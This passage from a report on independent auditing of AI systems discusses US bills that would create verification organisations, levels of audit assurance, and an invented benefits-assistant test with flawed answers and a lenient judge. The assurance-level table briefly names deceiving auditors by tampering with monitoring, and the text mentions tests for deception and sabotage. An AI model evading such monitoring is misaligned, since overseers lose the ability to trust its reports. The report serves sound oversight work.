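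DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a draft federal proposal under which the director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license and oversee IVOs. Commentators also disagree about whether these IVOs would audit developers or test their models. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) describes them as auditors of developers' compliance with transparency rules. Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, says in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that the draft calls for "an independent crash-test of the product", in which IVOs examine the models with their own tools.

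These would be very different jobs. A transparency auditor could confirm that a company had published its test results as promised, even if every reference answer was wrong. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a later bill from the House of Representatives, defines a "frontier AI framework" as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks. If lawmakers ask auditors to check compliance with such a framework, they should also say whether the auditors must rerun any tests.

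According to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*, the federal draft would require audits of large developers twice a year and protect the IVOs from some legal liability. The protection might make IVOs more willing to publish unfavorable findings, since developers would find it harder to sue them, but it would also remove one reason to be careful. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms and points to Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the fraudulent energy company Enron. The comparison would be weaker for an IVO with little to fear from a negligent report.

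None of these measures would require an outside check of a small company's benefits assistant, so the agency would have to obtain one through its contract.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Financial auditors have long had to tell readers how far to trust a conclusion. Their standards distinguish two levels of assurance.

For *reasonable assurance*, the higher of the two levels, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, the statement is fairly presented in all material respects". A company's annual audit works this way. For *limited assurance*, the auditor does less, mainly asking questions and looking for figures that seem out of line. The conclusion is worded negatively, such as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially misstated".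 Auditors often give this kind of conclusion on half-yearly accounts.

Suppose one checker compares 20 of the 500 reference answers in the invented answer key with the current rules, another compares 100, and both truthfully report finding no errors. With 95% confidence, the first can say only that no more than about 14% of the key (70 answers) is wrong, while the second can say no more than about 3% (15 answers). If 30 answers were wrong, the first checker would miss all of them about 29% of the time, and the second would almost never do so.

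Auditing standards don't translate the two levels into sample sizes like these. The auditor decides how much evidence is enough, partly by deciding how large an error would be *material*, meaning large enough to affect a reader's decision. An error of three points in a score of 92% is material if the agency requires at least 90%, but hardly matters if it requires only 75%. Before the check begins, the agency should therefore tell the checker what decision it faces.

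A checker may be unable to give high assurance for some claims, however much work they do. NIST warns that certain characteristics of AI systems can't be evaluated with the rigour this requires, because nobody can define them precisely enough to test. A checker could reasonably give high assurance that the harness recorded 460 passes, but much less that the assistant "treats claimants with respect".

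### Assurance levels for frontier AI

Brundage and colleagues have proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. At each higher level, auditors get additional access and rely less on the company's own statements.

| Level | Time | What the auditors see and do | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Test one system through an API; read some internal documents; largely trust the company's statements | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
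| AAL-2, moderate | Several months or more | Use grey-box access, samples of logs and staff interviews; repeat a sample of the company's own tests | Problems in anything they did not sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Use white-box access to all models; monitor continuously; examine any system or decision they choose | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
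| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Make unannounced inspections; use several independent teams, tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Evasion techniques that nobody has anticipated |

The highest level draws on arms control treaty verification because ordinary auditing has no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues think this level might one day be needed to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible with investment by the middle of that year, and the two highest levels in 2027 at the earliest.

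An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, though these figures are very uncertain. Audits at the two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Several of the people who made these estimates work for organisations that carry out or would carry out such audits, so they know the work but also have an interest in demand for it.

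The scheme's main advantage is that it requires auditors to disclose what they could have missed. Audits at lower levels can find mistakes and negligence but are much less likely to expose deliberate deception by a company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some standards in other fields would not count an AAL-1 engagement as an audit, and they want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. At AAL-2, auditors look for statistical signs that the model they tested is the one the public uses, which could have revealed the unannounced update in the earlier example.

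Engagements don't always fit a single level. Transluce's six-week pilot at OpenAI is as long as an AAL-1 audit, but its access to transcripts of earlier test runs is closer to AAL-2. In such cases, an auditor should report the details along with any overall level, or readers may assume the higher level applies to everything.

The levels also don't guarantee that auditors have checked the test data for errors. At AAL-2, auditors "reproduce a sample of internal evaluations to verify they were conducted as described", which would repeat any errors in the answer key. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors should protect the validity of tests and be free to define their own measures. But the description of the levels doesn't require anyone to have experts answer the questions or to mark a sample of responses by hand, so even a long audit with deep access could omit both.

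### Three regimes for one assistant

The invented test has three faults that an outside check should find: too many simple questions, some wrong reference answers and a lenient LLM judge. Correcting any one of them would lower the 92% score to between 86% and 89%. The table compares how a certified management system, a test by an accredited laboratory and an audit at AAL-2 would deal with them. AAL-2 is meant for frontier developers, so applying it here is only an illustration.

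| Fault | Management system certificate | Accredited laboratory | AAL-2 audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too many simple questions | Missed, unless the company's own procedure requires a comparison with real enquiries | Not corrected, but the report limits the result to the questions supplied | Found only if the auditors look at real use |
| Wrong reference answers | Missed if someone signed them off | Found if the laboratory is responsible for the key; otherwise covered by a disclaimer | Missed by a rerun; found if the auditors bring in a benefits expert |
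| Lenient judge | The auditors may notice that nobody validated it | Found when the laboratory validates its method | Missed by a rerun; found if people mark some responses |

The management system auditors would check whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. ISO/IEC 42001 includes controls on data quality and on documenting how the company verifies and validates its systems, so the auditors might well ask how it had validated its judge. If the company had no answer, they would record that as a weakness in its management, but they wouldn't calculate that the judge had added almost four points to the score.

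The laboratory would handle faults in the judge best, because ISO/IEC 17025 requires it to understand its own measuring instrument. Its results on the other faults depend on how the agency words the contract. If the task is to "test the assistant with the supplied questions and key", the laboratory can do excellent work and still report a score that is too high. Its report would include two correct disclaimers, but the agency may not read them. The laboratory has to find its own sample of enquiries and take responsibility for the answers if the task is instead to "estimate how often the assistant gives the public correct advice".

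The AAL-2 auditors would be the most likely of the three to find the 40 questions that the company deleted after its assistant got them wrong. Brundage and colleagues list selective use of favourable results among the problems this level can detect. But an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million or more, which is probably more than the assistant is worth to the agency.

The three faults call for cheaper, more specific work. The agency can sort 200 recent enquiries to find the real mix, pay two benefits advisers to answer 100 of the questions blind, and have them mark 200 of the assistant's responses. Any of the three regimes could include this work, but none clearly requires all of the tasks. The agency therefore has to do more than name a standard in the contract. It also has to list the parts of the test it wants checked and say how sure it needs to be about each.

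### Is it too early for standards?

There is a serious case for waiting to set a standard. NIST thinks AI testing is developing too fast for a specific technical standard. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), an overview by the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want, and adds that there is little agreement about the most important risks.

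A standard that requires a specific benchmark can become outdated before a committee revises it. Suppose a standard had told laboratories in 2024 to measure coding ability with SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI abandoned that benchmark in February 2026, and later abandoned the replacement it had recommended. If the committee needed years to revise the standard, laboratories would have had to keep using a broken test, and developers would have had good reason to train for it.

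Marks also warns from experience that organisations become good at showing that they completed an assessment, and may lose sight of whether they assessed the right risk. A detailed standard gives them more checklist items to complete. Laws can have the same effect if they define the task badly. The Center for Democracy and Technology cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

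But waiting also has drawbacks, because weak checks continue under names that make them sound strong. The White House accord commits six companies to outside assessments without defining who may do them. Commentators disagree about whether an IVO would test models or read documents. In the benefits example, the company could pay a friend of its founder to rerun the 500 questions and then advertise the assistant as "independently verified". Without an agreed definition of that term, the agency could not easily say the claim was false.

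Benchmarks, agent tools and techniques for getting the best out of a model change quickly, so a standard that specified them would soon be out of date. The methods for checking a test change much more slowly. In 1978, statisticians published the formula that corrects for a lenient judge, and weighting a sample to match a population is older still. Having two experts answer the questions without seeing the answer key will work just as well on next year's models. A standard could require these checks now and leave the choice of benchmark to the evaluator.

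ISO/IEC 17025 already takes this approach to laboratories of every kind. It requires a validated method and an estimate of uncertainty without naming the method, so the same text can apply to tests of blood and concrete. NIST's outline similarly prescribes no methods but sets firm expectations for documentation. A careless checker can satisfy such general rules on paper, so they depend on accreditation bodies whose staff can tell good AI testing from bad. Brundage and colleagues propose an additional body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees company auditors in the United States.

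This solution suits accuracy tests like the benefits example better than tests for deception or sabotage, where evaluators still disagree about what counts as good evidence. A standard for those tests should let a checker report that the evidence supports no conclusion. Financial auditors issue a *disclaimer of opinion* when they can't obtain enough evidence about something important, and investors treat it as a serious warning. If AI auditors had the same option, a company could not present an inconclusive check as a favourable one.
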